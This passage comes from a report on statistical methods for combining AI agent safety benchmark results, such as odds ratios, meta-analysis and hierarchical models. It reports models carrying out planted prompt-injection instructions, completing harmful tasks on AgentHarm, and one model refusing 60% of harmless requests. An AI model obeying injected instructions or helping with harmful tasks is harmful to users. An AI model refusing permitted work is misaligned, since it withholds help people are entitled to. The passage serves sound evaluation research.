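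The benchmark effect covers everything that shifts all models equally, such as easy cases or a lenient judge. Subtracting one model's log odds from another's on the same benchmark removes the overall level and the benchmark effect. This leaves the difference between the two model effects, plus any interaction, meaning whatever makes a benchmark unusually easy or hard for one model. If interactions are small, every benchmark estimates nearly the same difference between the models, even when absolute rates differ widely across benchmarks.

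AI safety research already has an example of this kind of pooling, although it tests people rather than agents. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which some novices could use language models and others had only the internet. The researchers estimated the difference between the groups on each of five tasks, using data from all five to inform each estimate. They chose this over analysing each task separately after comparing how well the two approaches predicted results that were not used to fit them.

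### Model B against Model A

The Singapore–Korea data allow a direct test of the idea. On the Korean scenarios in the Singapore pipeline, Model B was fully safe in 33 runs and not fully safe in 22, so its odds of a fully safe run were 1.5. Model A was fully safe in 26 runs and not fully safe in 30, so its odds were 0.87. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.87, or 1.73. The variance of its logarithm is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.8 to 3.7.

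| Scenarios | Pipeline | Model A fully safe | Model B fully safe | Odds ratio, B against A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Singapore | 26/56 | 33/55 | 1.73 | 0.8–3.7 |
| Korean | Korean | 22/55 | 27/51 | 1.69 | 0.8–3.6 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 31/60 | 60/60 | 113 | 7–1,900 |
| Singapore | Korean | 34/60 | 59/60 | 45 | 6–350 |

The third row includes the 0.5 correction for Model B's lack of unsafe runs.

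On the Korean scenarios, the two laboratories found nearly the same odds ratio between the models, although both models did slightly worse in the Korean pipeline. Such close agreement is partly luck, because with samples this small, two laboratories measuring the same true odds ratio would typically get estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5. Pooling the two estimates gives an odds ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.9.

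The odds ratio between Model B and Model A depends on the scenarios. The pooled value on the Singapore scenarios is about 62, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference from 1.7. A random-effects analysis of all four results gives an odds ratio of 6.4, with a prediction interval from 0.06 to 670. I² is 82%, compared with 87% for Model B's own safety rate, so comparing Model B with Model A removed almost none of the heterogeneity.

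Pooling works much better for the comparison of Model C with Model A. The four odds ratios are 1.14, 0.66, 0.69 and 0.92, which pool to 0.84 with an interval from 0.58 to 1.22. I² is zero, down from 40% for Model C's own rate. Some of that drop is automatic, because a comparison includes the sampling error of both models, so differences between benchmarks make up a smaller share of the variation. Even so, an auditor could reasonably report that Models A and C are about equally safe at this kind of work, but could not make a similar general statement about Model B.

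### When the benchmark effect does not cancel

The difference in difficulty between the Singapore and Korean scenarios depends on the model. With the pipelines combined, Model A was fully safe in 54% of runs on the Singapore scenarios and 43% on the Korean ones, while Model B's rate fell from 99.2% to 57%. If the Korean scenarios were harder by the same amount in log odds for every model, Model B's rate would have fallen only to 98.7%. Either something in the Korean scenarios is particularly difficult for Model B, or something in the Singapore scenarios suits it.

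A safeguard's effect can also depend on the model. On AgentHarm, the refusal instruction helped GPT-4o far more than Mistral Large 2, so an average effect across models would not describe either one accurately.

The choice of effect measure can hide or exaggerate an interaction. A risk ratio can be calculated for an event or for its absence, and Deeks and colleagues point out that the two sometimes lead to dramatically different summaries. Model B's fully safe rate was 1.3 times Model A's in both tests on the Korean scenarios, and 1.9 and 1.7 times on the Singapore ones, which looks like moderate variation. Its unsafe rate was about three quarters of Model A's on the Korean scenarios and between 0% and 4% on the Singapore ones. An analyst could make the results look consistent by choosing the safe-rate ratio, but Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing a measure for its consistency,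 because the pooled estimate may then look more precise than it is.

Cancelling also requires that both models face the same cases, and dropped runs can undermine this. Baek and colleagues could not score safety in nine of Model B's 60 runs on the Korean scenarios and five of Model A's, because the agent never reached the risky step. If all nine of Model B's missing runs had been unsafe and all five of Model A's safe, the odds ratio would be 1.0 instead of 1.69. If Model B's had all been safe and Model A's all unsafe, it would be 2.6.

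Repeated runs of the same scenario also make the intervals in the table too narrow, as they did for the absolute rates. A better analysis would compare the models within each scenario and then combine the six comparisons. Scenarios that are unusually hard for both models would cancel out, leaving only those that are hard for one and not the other.

### Models that nobody has tested together

Developers often choose different benchmarks, so an auditor may need to compare two models that have never taken the same test. Network meta-analysis does this through a third model. If one test compares Model B with Model A and another compares Model C with Model A, then:

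log odds ratio (B against C) = log odds ratio (B against A) − log odds ratio (C against A)

An indirect comparison is less precise than either of the two direct comparisons it is based on, because their variances add. With many models, the tests form a network, and software estimates all the differences between models together from direct and indirect evidence.

The method assumes consistency, meaning that the true difference between B and A is the same in the tests that compared B with A as in those that compared C with A. The Singapore–Korea data include cases where this holds and where it fails. Suppose Singapore had tested only Models A and B, and Korea only Models A and C, both on the Korean scenarios. The indirect odds ratio for B against C would be 1.73/0.92, or 1.9. The institutes' direct comparisons gave 2.6 and 1.8, so the indirect comparison would have worked.

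Now suppose that Model B had been compared with Model A only on the Singapore scenarios, in the Korean pipeline, where the odds ratio was 45. The indirect estimate for B against C would then be 45/0.92, or 49. The direct comparison on the Korean scenarios in the same pipeline gave 1.8, so for someone interested in work like those scenarios, the indirect estimate would be too high by a factor of 27.

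An analyst with only those two comparisons could not detect the error. Detecting it requires a closed loop, in which a different test compares B with C directly. A single leaderboard that runs all three models cannot provide this check, because odds ratios calculated from the same test are always arithmetically consistent.

A network also has to be connected. If one group of models has been tested only on one set of benchmarks and a second group only on a separate set, no chain of comparisons links the two groups. A Bayesian program will still produce an estimate of the difference between them, but that estimate comes from the analyst's assumptions.

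### Measuring how much of a score belongs to the model

Pooling comparisons therefore works to the extent that model effects are large and interactions are small. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, provides a way to measure both. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) applies it to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks of agents' ability in areas such as web browsing, programming and customer service. None of the nine is a safety benchmark. The data contain 29,923 runs, each marked as a success or a failure, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. A model at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.

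Hardy and colleagues extended the four-part sum above with terms for the scaffold, the individual task and their interactions, and estimated the variance of each term. The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variance in models' scores, all measured under the same conditions, that comes from lasting differences between models. For b benchmarks with t tasks each, run in s scaffolds, the formula is:

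reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/b + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(b·s) + V(model × task)/(b·t) + V(residual)/(b·t·s)]

V stands for variance. The benchmark effect cancels when models are compared, as do the effects of an easy task or a strong scaffold that helps every model equally. The interaction between model and task shrinks only when the evaluator adds more tasks, and the same holds for benchmarks and scaffolds.

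The published estimates show how this works for 450 tasks in one scaffold. The last two columns divide each variance as the formula requires.

| Source of variance | Variance | One benchmark, 450 tasks | Nine benchmarks, 50 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
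| Model × task | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Residual | 3.29 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| **Reliability of the ranking** | | **0.46** | **0.75** |

Hardy and colleagues' own projections, which account for the uncertainty in every variance, rise from 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks averages out each model's luck with particular benchmarks without changing the number of runs.

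The task terms are tiny in both columns, so more tasks would barely help. Nine benchmarks and one scaffold would reach a reliability of only 0.76 even with unlimited tasks. Splitting the same 450 runs between two scaffolds would give 0.83. These figures are rough, because most benchmarks have only two scaffolds and none has more than three. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-scaffold interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.61.

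The case for comparing models rather than relying on absolute scores is clearest when the same variances are used to calculate absolute reliability, which measures whether a model would get a similar score under new conditions. All the variance that cancelled out of the ranking now counts as error, including a benchmark variance of 6.0, ten times the variance between models. Extending Hardy and colleagues' formula for a single benchmark to nine gives an absolute reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.75 for the ranking. For one benchmark, it is 0.07, compared with 0.46. Hardy and colleagues also estimated both reliabilities separately for each benchmark, using raw scores, and found that absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine and close to zero on several.

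### Models, systems and scaffolds

Reliability also depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. A buyer choosing between finished products is ranking systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, and can count the scaffold's contribution as part of the product. On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

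| Benchmark | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so it ranks systems very precisely, but its ranking depends so much on the scaffold that we can learn little about the models from it. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest gain from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

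Hardy and colleagues also estimated how consistently the same models would rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals are wide, with Online-Mind2Web's running from 0.004 to 0.577.

A scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many it solves. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. They could not tell which had more effect on overall benchmark results. If the same holds for safety tests, a model could have the same unsafe rate under two scaffolds but fail in different situations.

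### Does pooling predict other benchmarks?

Hardy and colleagues tested their pooled model effects against four other agent benchmarks, excluding from the estimates any leaderboard benchmark that overlapped with the one they were predicting. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.789 for the pooled effects and 0.463 for a plain mean of the leaderboard scores. Without ties, these correspond to about 89% and 73% of pairs in the same order.

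The advantage appeared on all four benchmarks, but three of them shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard. The 95% interval for the difference included zero on all four. A combined analysis gave 0.63 against 0.43.

The plain mean was also at a disadvantage because only nine of the 54 models had been run on every benchmark. A model tested mainly on hard benchmarks gets a low mean, and the pooled analysis corrects for this. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from adjusting for incomplete data. An auditor would need the same adjustment when developers report different sets of safety tests.

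Hardy and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset, the Harbor Index, which contains 82 difficult tasks from 29 agent benchmarks, with results for nine models in four scaffolds. They used the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks each and again found that spreading tasks across benchmarks made rankings more reliable.

Pooling could also make testing cheaper. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks per benchmark would cost about $8,100 and still give a ranking reliability of 0.71. But reliability also depends on which benchmarks are pooled. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separated the models most clearly, lowered it more than removing any other benchmark.

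### Conditions for the same gain in safety testing

All of these results concern ability. Models that are good at programming tend to be good at other agent tasks, so pooling can detect a model effect that is consistent across tasks. The results don't show whether safety has a similar effect, and safety rankings from different benchmarks often disagree. If the variance between models were a tenth as large and all else stayed the same, nine benchmarks would give a ranking reliability of 0.23 instead of 0.75. If the variance were zero, the reliability would be zero regardless of the number of benchmarks.

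The formula also treats each benchmark as a random draw from one population, with independent interactions. Safety benchmarks could violate this assumption systematically. A model trained to follow instructions closely might do badly whenever the danger comes from an instruction, whether from a criminal or a planted email, and do well whenever the danger is breaking a rule. Nine benchmarks that test dangerous instructions would then agree with each other and produce a reliable ranking of obedience, which readers could easily mistake for a ranking of safety.

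Safety benchmarks also need enough failures to distinguish between models. Deeks and colleagues note that a study with no events contributes no information about a ratio. Kimi K2.5 carried out none of InjecAgent's attacks, and if another model also carried out none, the benchmark could not show which is safer.

Finally, the tests have to overlap. A few shared models and scaffolds were enough to connect the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Although 11 of its 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, one general-purpose scaffold covers eight benchmarks and a second links the ninth to the rest. Developers of safety benchmarks could do the same by agreeing on a small set of reference models and one common scaffold to run alongside their own.

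An auditor could not determine from even a perfectly reliable ranking whether the safest model is safe enough. Converting an odds ratio back into an absolute rate requires a baseline rate for the comparison model, and that baseline has all the problems of an absolute score.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

Hardy and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains such models as a compromise between complete pooling, which treats all test items as if they had the same success rate, and no pooling, which estimates each item's rate separately. This compromise, called partial pooling, assumes that the items' rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and uses it to adjust each rate.

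The adjustment is called shrinkage, because it pulls each result towards the mean. With the random-effects model from the previous section, the adjusted log odds are:

w × own result + (1 − w) × pooled mean, where w = τ²/(τ² + v)

As before, v is the sampling variance and τ² is the variance between tests. Noisy results move far toward the mean, while precise results move little unless the tests barely differ. Model A's four tests differed little, so w is about 0.14 and its fully safe rates of 40% to 57% move to between 48% and 50%. A fully Bayesian analysis would also allow for uncertainty about τ² and the mean.

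The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. Averaging all the items gives 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance midway between the two scores, with an interval that includes both.

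Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results each. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the prior, the analyst's starting assumption about how much areas differ. Their example uses a prior centred on small differences, with a scale of 0.1 in log odds, but coding and reasoning each turned out to lie about 0.9 from their midpoint. Thousands of items can provide enough evidence to outweigh such a prior. With only 20 items per area and the true spread fixed at 0.1, the formula above would move a coding score of 47% about 95% of the way to the mean. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to state their priors openly and to check what results those priors imply before seeing the data.

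Their rule for declaring two models equivalent needs more caution. They treat performance as equivalent if the narrower of the two models' intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with very few safety tests has a wide interval, which may contain the other model's interval only because there is too little data. Auditors can avoid this problem by calculating an interval for the difference between the models and judging it against a margin they fixed in advance.

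Other researchers have used hierarchical models to get more from limited tests:

- Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. According to NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, models of this family gave estimates similar to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently when they suited the data.
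- *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar wording so that near-copies do not count as independent evidence. This could help with AgentHarm's four versions of each task.
- Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimated the chance that a model would succeed in all of 60 attempts at a task after seeing only ten. The average error was 4.9 percentage points, against 12.0 for a calculation from each task's observed success rate. They tested only mathematics and science questions, but an auditor might similarly want to know whether an agent would stay safe 60 times in a row.

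All of these methods assume exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results the analyst has no reason to expect one test to differ from another in a particular direction. Shrinkage lowers Model B's perfect score on the Singapore scenarios to 95% because Model B did badly on the Korean ones, but if the two sets test different skills, the Korean results should not affect the Singapore estimate. The analyst could add a level to the statistical model so that each result moves mainly towards others from the same set of scenarios. With only two sets, however, the prior would largely determine how far each result moves.

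## The case for keeping the scores separate

An analyst who suspects that two tests measure different skills can also keep their results separate. Li and colleagues did this when they published their four-benchmark comparison as a table with one column per benchmark and declined to merge the columns into a single leaderboard. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks and concluded that a safety score should always come with an explanation of what it measures, how the benchmark calculates it and which models were tested.

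Neither team opposes combined scores in principle. Li and colleagues want the field to agree on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks with unified metrics, which would make scores easier to combine. Wang and colleagues tested whether one benchmark score can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model, but did not test dashboards that combine several scores. The case against a pooled score therefore depends on how averaging affects the results.

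### What the average would measure

An agent's average success rate over a known mix of tasks has a clear meaning, because it is the share of that work the agent will complete. The three scores that Wang and colleagues collected for 18 models have no shared unit of this kind:

- **R-Judge specificity.** In R-Judge, the model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that it labels correctly.
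- **InjecAgent robustness.** This is the share of valid responses in which the model did not carry out the planted instruction.
- **AgentHarm safety.** This is one minus the average share of grading criteria that the agent met on harmful tasks.

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.40, 0.77 and 0.81. The first is a fraction of 270 records, the second is a fraction of 238 responses, and the third comes from partial credit on 44 tasks. Their mean is 0.66, but this is not the fraction of safe events in any set. A company therefore could not subtract the mean from 1 and multiply the result, 0.34, by its number of tasks to estimate how many incidents it would have.

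R-Judge fits least well with the other benchmarks because it tests how well a model monitors other agents. Li and colleagues leave it out of their 40 behavioural benchmarks for this reason.

Averaging within a benchmark can be easier to justify than averaging across benchmarks, because a company can control some risks but not others. This answers the objection that every benchmark score is already an average, so anyone who refuses to average different constructs (the properties that tests are meant to measure) should arguably reject those scores too. AgentHarm's score, for example, covers eight categories of harm. A company that opens its agent to the public cannot choose which kinds of harm malicious users will ask for, so the average is at least a rough guide to its exposure. But the company can decide whether the agent reads email from strangers, and if the agent does not, a score for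 planted instructions has little bearing on the company's risk.

### Two models with almost the same mean

Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.64, 0.60 and 0.75 on the same three measures. Its mean is 0.663, compared with 0.660 for Claude 3 Haiku. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so they are only here to illustrate the arithmetic.

The means are close because a plain average lets a strong result make up for a weak one. Nova Pro's lead of 0.24 on R-Judge is nearly cancelled by Claude 3 Haiku's leads of 0.17 on InjecAgent and 0.06 on AgentHarm, which total 0.23. The average therefore hides two clear differences. If the test cases are independent, the 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.32 for Nova Pro's lead on R-Judge and about 0.09 to 0.24 for Claude 3 Haiku's lead on InjecAgent. Only the AgentHarm gap could easily be due to chance.

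Small changes to the rule for combining the scores change which model looks safer.

| Rule | Claude 3 Haiku | Nova Pro | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.660 | 0.663 | Nova Pro |
| Half the weight on R-Judge | 0.595 | 0.658 | Nova Pro |
| Half the weight on InjecAgent | 0.688 | 0.648 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Half the weight on AgentHarm | 0.698 | 0.685 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Equal weights, with balanced accuracy for R-Judge | 0.697 | 0.687 | Claude 3 Haiku |
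| Worst score | 0.40 | 0.60 | Nova Pro |

In the second to fourth rows, the other two benchmarks get a quarter of the weight each. If InjecAgent and AgentHarm have equal weights, Nova Pro wins whenever R-Judge's weight is above 32.4% of the total, and weighting all three benchmarks equally puts it at 33.3%.

The fifth row keeps the weights equal but changes the R-Judge metric. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on safe and unsafe records. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision). A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results. Specificity has the opposite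 weakness, since a model that labels every record safe scores 1.

Pooled scores also depend on the treatment of unusable answers. InjecAgent could not score 62 of Claude 3 Haiku's 300 responses and 25 of Nova Pro's. The equal-weight means are 0.61 and 0.65 if those responses count as successful attacks, but both are 0.68 if they count as safe.

Nova Pro and Claude 3 Haiku both have a mean score of 0.66, so a buyer who knows what the model is for can choose more easily from the separate scores. A company that wants a monitor to check other agents' records would look at R-Judge, where Nova Pro is better at recognising harmless behaviour and has the higher balanced accuracy. A company that wants an assistant to read incoming email would look at InjecAgent, where Claude 3 Haiku is better. The second company should also know that Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of harmless requests that resembled harmful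 ones in a further test by Wang and colleagues.

An average can also hide a failure on one benchmark. GPT-4.1 nano has the best InjecAgent score of the 18 models, 0.94, and its mean of 0.72 is well above those of Claude 3 Haiku and Nova Pro. But its AgentHarm safety score is 0.42, so on average it met 58% of the criteria for completing harmful tasks.

Newer models show the same effect. In Li and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 35B have the same mean unsafe rate, 32%. GPT-5.4 was safer by 12 percentage points on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but less safe by 24 points on AgentDojo, where its unsafe rate was 100%. If someone had mistaken AgentDojo's safe rate for its unsafe rate, the correct means would be 7% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Qwen. A reader might question a score of 100% if it were reported separately, but a mean of 32% looks unremarkable.

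### Rules that limit compensation

Other ways of combining scores let high scores do less to offset low ones. The geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product, penalises uneven scores. It gives Claude 3 Haiku 0.63 and Nova Pro 0.66. A worst-score rule counts only the lowest score, which suits an auditor who believes an attacker will find an agent's weakest point.

Ranking models by their worst score treats 0.40 on one benchmark as equal to 0.40 on another, so the benchmark with the hardest cases or strictest scorer tends to determine the result. AgentDojo gave the highest unsafe rate for 11 of Li and colleagues' 12 models, all except Grok 4.20. A worst-score ranking would therefore be almost the same as an AgentDojo ranking, and would inherit any error in the AgentDojo figures. The rule also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, since an extra benchmark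 can make a model's worst score worse but never better.

If each relevant risk has its own pass mark, nobody has to compare scores across benchmarks. Someone still has to justify each pass mark, but a specialist in prompt injection can set one for that risk without deciding how many successful injections are as bad as one case of fraud.

### An old dispute about meta-analysis

Critics faulted Smith and Glass's review of psychotherapy for the quality of its evidence as well as for mixing apples and oranges. In his 1978 reply, "An Exercise in Mega-Silliness", the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that they had combined good and bad studies, and that a large quantity of poor evidence does not add up to good evidence. In 1995 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein called meta-analysis "statistical alchemy". He was concerned that averages leave out details, such as how ill the patients were, that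 a doctor needs when treating a particular person.

The criticism has continued in psychology, where *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (2017) objects to reducing different designs and measurement scales to one "magic number". It also makes nearly the opposite complaint about a meta-analysis of whether self-control runs out with use, which covered only one type of experiment and so was too narrow a basis for deciding whether the effect exists. Both complaints could apply to agent safety benchmarks, which measure different things but mostly in similar sandboxes.

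Defenders of meta-analysis reply that varied studies help answer a broader question, which *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?* describes as the usual goal. Glass replied to Eysenck that reviewers should measure whether weak studies give different results instead of assuming that they do. Reviewers can answer Feinstein similarly, by analysing subgroups of patients separately.

These replies are convincing when there are many studies. With four benchmarks, an analyst cannot separate the effects of the scorer, the scaffold and the type of risk. Deeks and colleagues question the value of such investigations when there are very few studies. Feinstein's objection is therefore harder to answer for agent safety than for a drug with fifty trials.

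### What Cochrane recommends instead

Deeks and colleagues list "Do not do a meta-analysis" among the options for reviewers whose studies disagree. They warn that an average may mislead when results vary considerably, particularly when studies point in different directions. Benchmarks comparing Claude 3 Haiku and Nova Pro disagree in this way, with one favouring Nova Pro and two favouring Claude 3 Haiku.

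However, Cochrane's chapter on the alternatives, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), only partly supports the sceptics. McKenzie and Brennan accept missing data, incompatible effect measures and serious bias as reasons not to pool. They are less sympathetic to reviewers who cite diversity, because any other method of synthesis has the same problem. For example, if two benchmarks are too different to average, their median is no easier to interpret.

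Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, estimate that 32% of reviews of health interventions do not use meta-analysis, often without explaining how they reached their conclusions. In their nine-item guideline, they ask reviewers to explain, among other things, how they grouped the studies, which common metric they used, how they chose which results to emphasise and what limits the synthesis has. Reviewers should also make sure that their conclusion answers the question their method addresses, because each method answers a different one.

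| Method | Data needed from each study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random-effects meta-analysis | Estimate and its variance | What is the average effect? |
| Median and range | Estimate | How widely do the observed effects vary? |
| Combining P values | P value and direction | Is there an effect in at least one study? |
| Counting directions | Direction | Is there any evidence of an effect? |

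Reviewers can also present the results without any synthesis. McKenzie and Brennan recommend converting results to a common metric where possible, grouping them by an important characteristic, and listing the most trustworthy first. A safety auditor could group results by risk and start each group with the benchmarks whose scorers have been checked best.

An effect direction plot condenses such a table into arrows. For Nova Pro against Claude 3 Haiku, it would show an upward arrow for risk recognition and downward arrows for prompt injection and harmful requests. Readers can see the conflict immediately, but not that the AgentHarm difference is small and uncertain. One version of the plot combines several outcomes into a single arrow, using a rule based partly on statistical significance. McKenzie and Brennan say this version needs more work before they can recommend it.

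An evidence map shows which questions researchers have studied, regardless of what they found. Abreu Scherer and colleagues list evidence mapping as one purpose of safety reviews, and Li and colleagues made such a map by sorting their 40 benchmarks into ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks mainly cover dangers from agents interacting with each other, and four cover misuse by the user. None focuses mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rephrases a request.

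The map also shows that averaging every available benchmark equally would give interactions between agents more than twice the weight of misuse, and robustness almost none. Those weights would depend only on which tests researchers happened to write.

### Counting significant results

Without a formal synthesis, readers often count how many studies found a statistically significant effect. McKenzie and Brennan call this method unacceptable because it treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence that there is none.

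In the Singapore–Korea comparison of Models A and B, for example, Model B was safer in all four tests, but the interval for the odds ratio excluded 1 only in the two tests on the Singapore scenarios. Counting significant results would give two out of four, which looks like an even split, even though the other two tests also favoured Model B and agreed closely with each other.

More studies can make the problem worse. Suppose one model is safer than another, and each benchmark has a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. An auditor who requires significant results on most benchmarks will reach the right conclusion about 5% of the time with ten independent benchmarks, and about 0.1% of the time with fifty. As the number of benchmarks grows, the share of significant results tends toward 30% and becomes less likely to exceed half. A meta-analysis of the same fifty results would detect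 the difference almost every time if the true effects were similar.

Counting only the direction of each result avoids this error, but it treats an odds ratio of 1.7 the same as one of 113. It also needs many studies, because even if two models were equally safe, one of them would come out ahead in all of four independent tests 12.5% of the time.

### A pooled accuracy for AI diagnosis

Medical researchers have pooled results across many AI systems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. Its random-effects analysis gave an overall diagnostic accuracy of 52.1% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

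This is an easier case for pooling than agent safety, because every study measured whether a model reached the correct diagnosis. Even so, the 52.1% average is of little use to a hospital choosing a system, because it combines older models such as GPT-3.5 with newer ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and specialties as different as psychiatry and radiology. A particular model's accuracy in a particular specialty could easily fall outside the confidence interval, which applies only to the average.

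The studies' prompts also varied. When a study tried several prompts with one model, Takita and colleagues averaged the results. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could work out how the prompts affected accuracy.

The comparisons with doctors were more informative. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models (interval 4.4 to 27.1). For doctors still in training, the difference was 0.6 points, but the interval ran from −14.5 to 15.7, so either side could have a large advantage. These results cover models available by mid-2024.

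Pooling also let Takita and colleagues test Eysenck's objection directly. They rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because the test set was small or might have appeared in the model's training data. The results changed little when they analyzed only the other 20 studies. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would not reveal a problem that affected both groups of studies.

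### Choosing from a profile

The argument about hidden weights still supports pooling, because an auditor with 40 separate scores has to weigh them somehow to recommend a model. McKenzie and Brennan likewise warn that readers of a review without a synthesis will try to draw their own conclusions and may do so badly.

But some choices between models don't require weighting the benchmarks. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on all three, 11 can be ruled out because another model did at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Nova Pro is ruled out because both o3-mini and Amazon's own Nova Lite beat it on all three. An auditor free to choose any model could therefore reject Nova Pro without deciding how it compares with Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though, and the method rules out fewer models as the number of scores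 grows. With 40 benchmarks, it might rule out almost none, since nearly every model could be best at something.

A company that knows how it will deploy an agent has fewer scores to compare. If the agent works alone and keeps no memory between sessions, the company can set aside the benchmarks on interactions between agents and on memory. It may then rule out more models by setting pass marks for the remaining risks.

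If a real trade-off remains, supporters of pooling are right that the auditor needs weights and should state them, preferably before seeing the results. Publishing the separate scores lets other users apply their own weights, which they could not do with only the mean. The auditor can also report how far the weights would have to change to reverse the recommendation. For Claude 3 Haiku and Nova Pro, moving one percentage point of weight away from R-Judge is enough to reverse it.

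## Whether the benchmarks measure a common property

Claude 3 Haiku and Nova Pro swap ranks after a tiny change in the weights because each scores better than the other on some benchmarks and worse on others. If all agent safety benchmarks measured one property with some error, such conflicts would be uncommon because the benchmarks would rank models in roughly the same order, and averaging would cancel much of the error. If the benchmarks measure unrelated properties, the average doesn't estimate any common quantity.

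In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether tests measure the same property. Tests of the same property should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). Two studies from 2026 have enough data to try these checks on agent safety benchmarks, but neither has enough to settle whether the benchmarks measure a common property.

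### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested each model on 50 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, 50 attacks in each AgentDojo workspace, and 50 InjecAgent attacks in their more forceful wording. For ODCV-Bench, they used the benchmark's published results, which cover 78 to 80 runs per model. The table gives the unsafe rates as published.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
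|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
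| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

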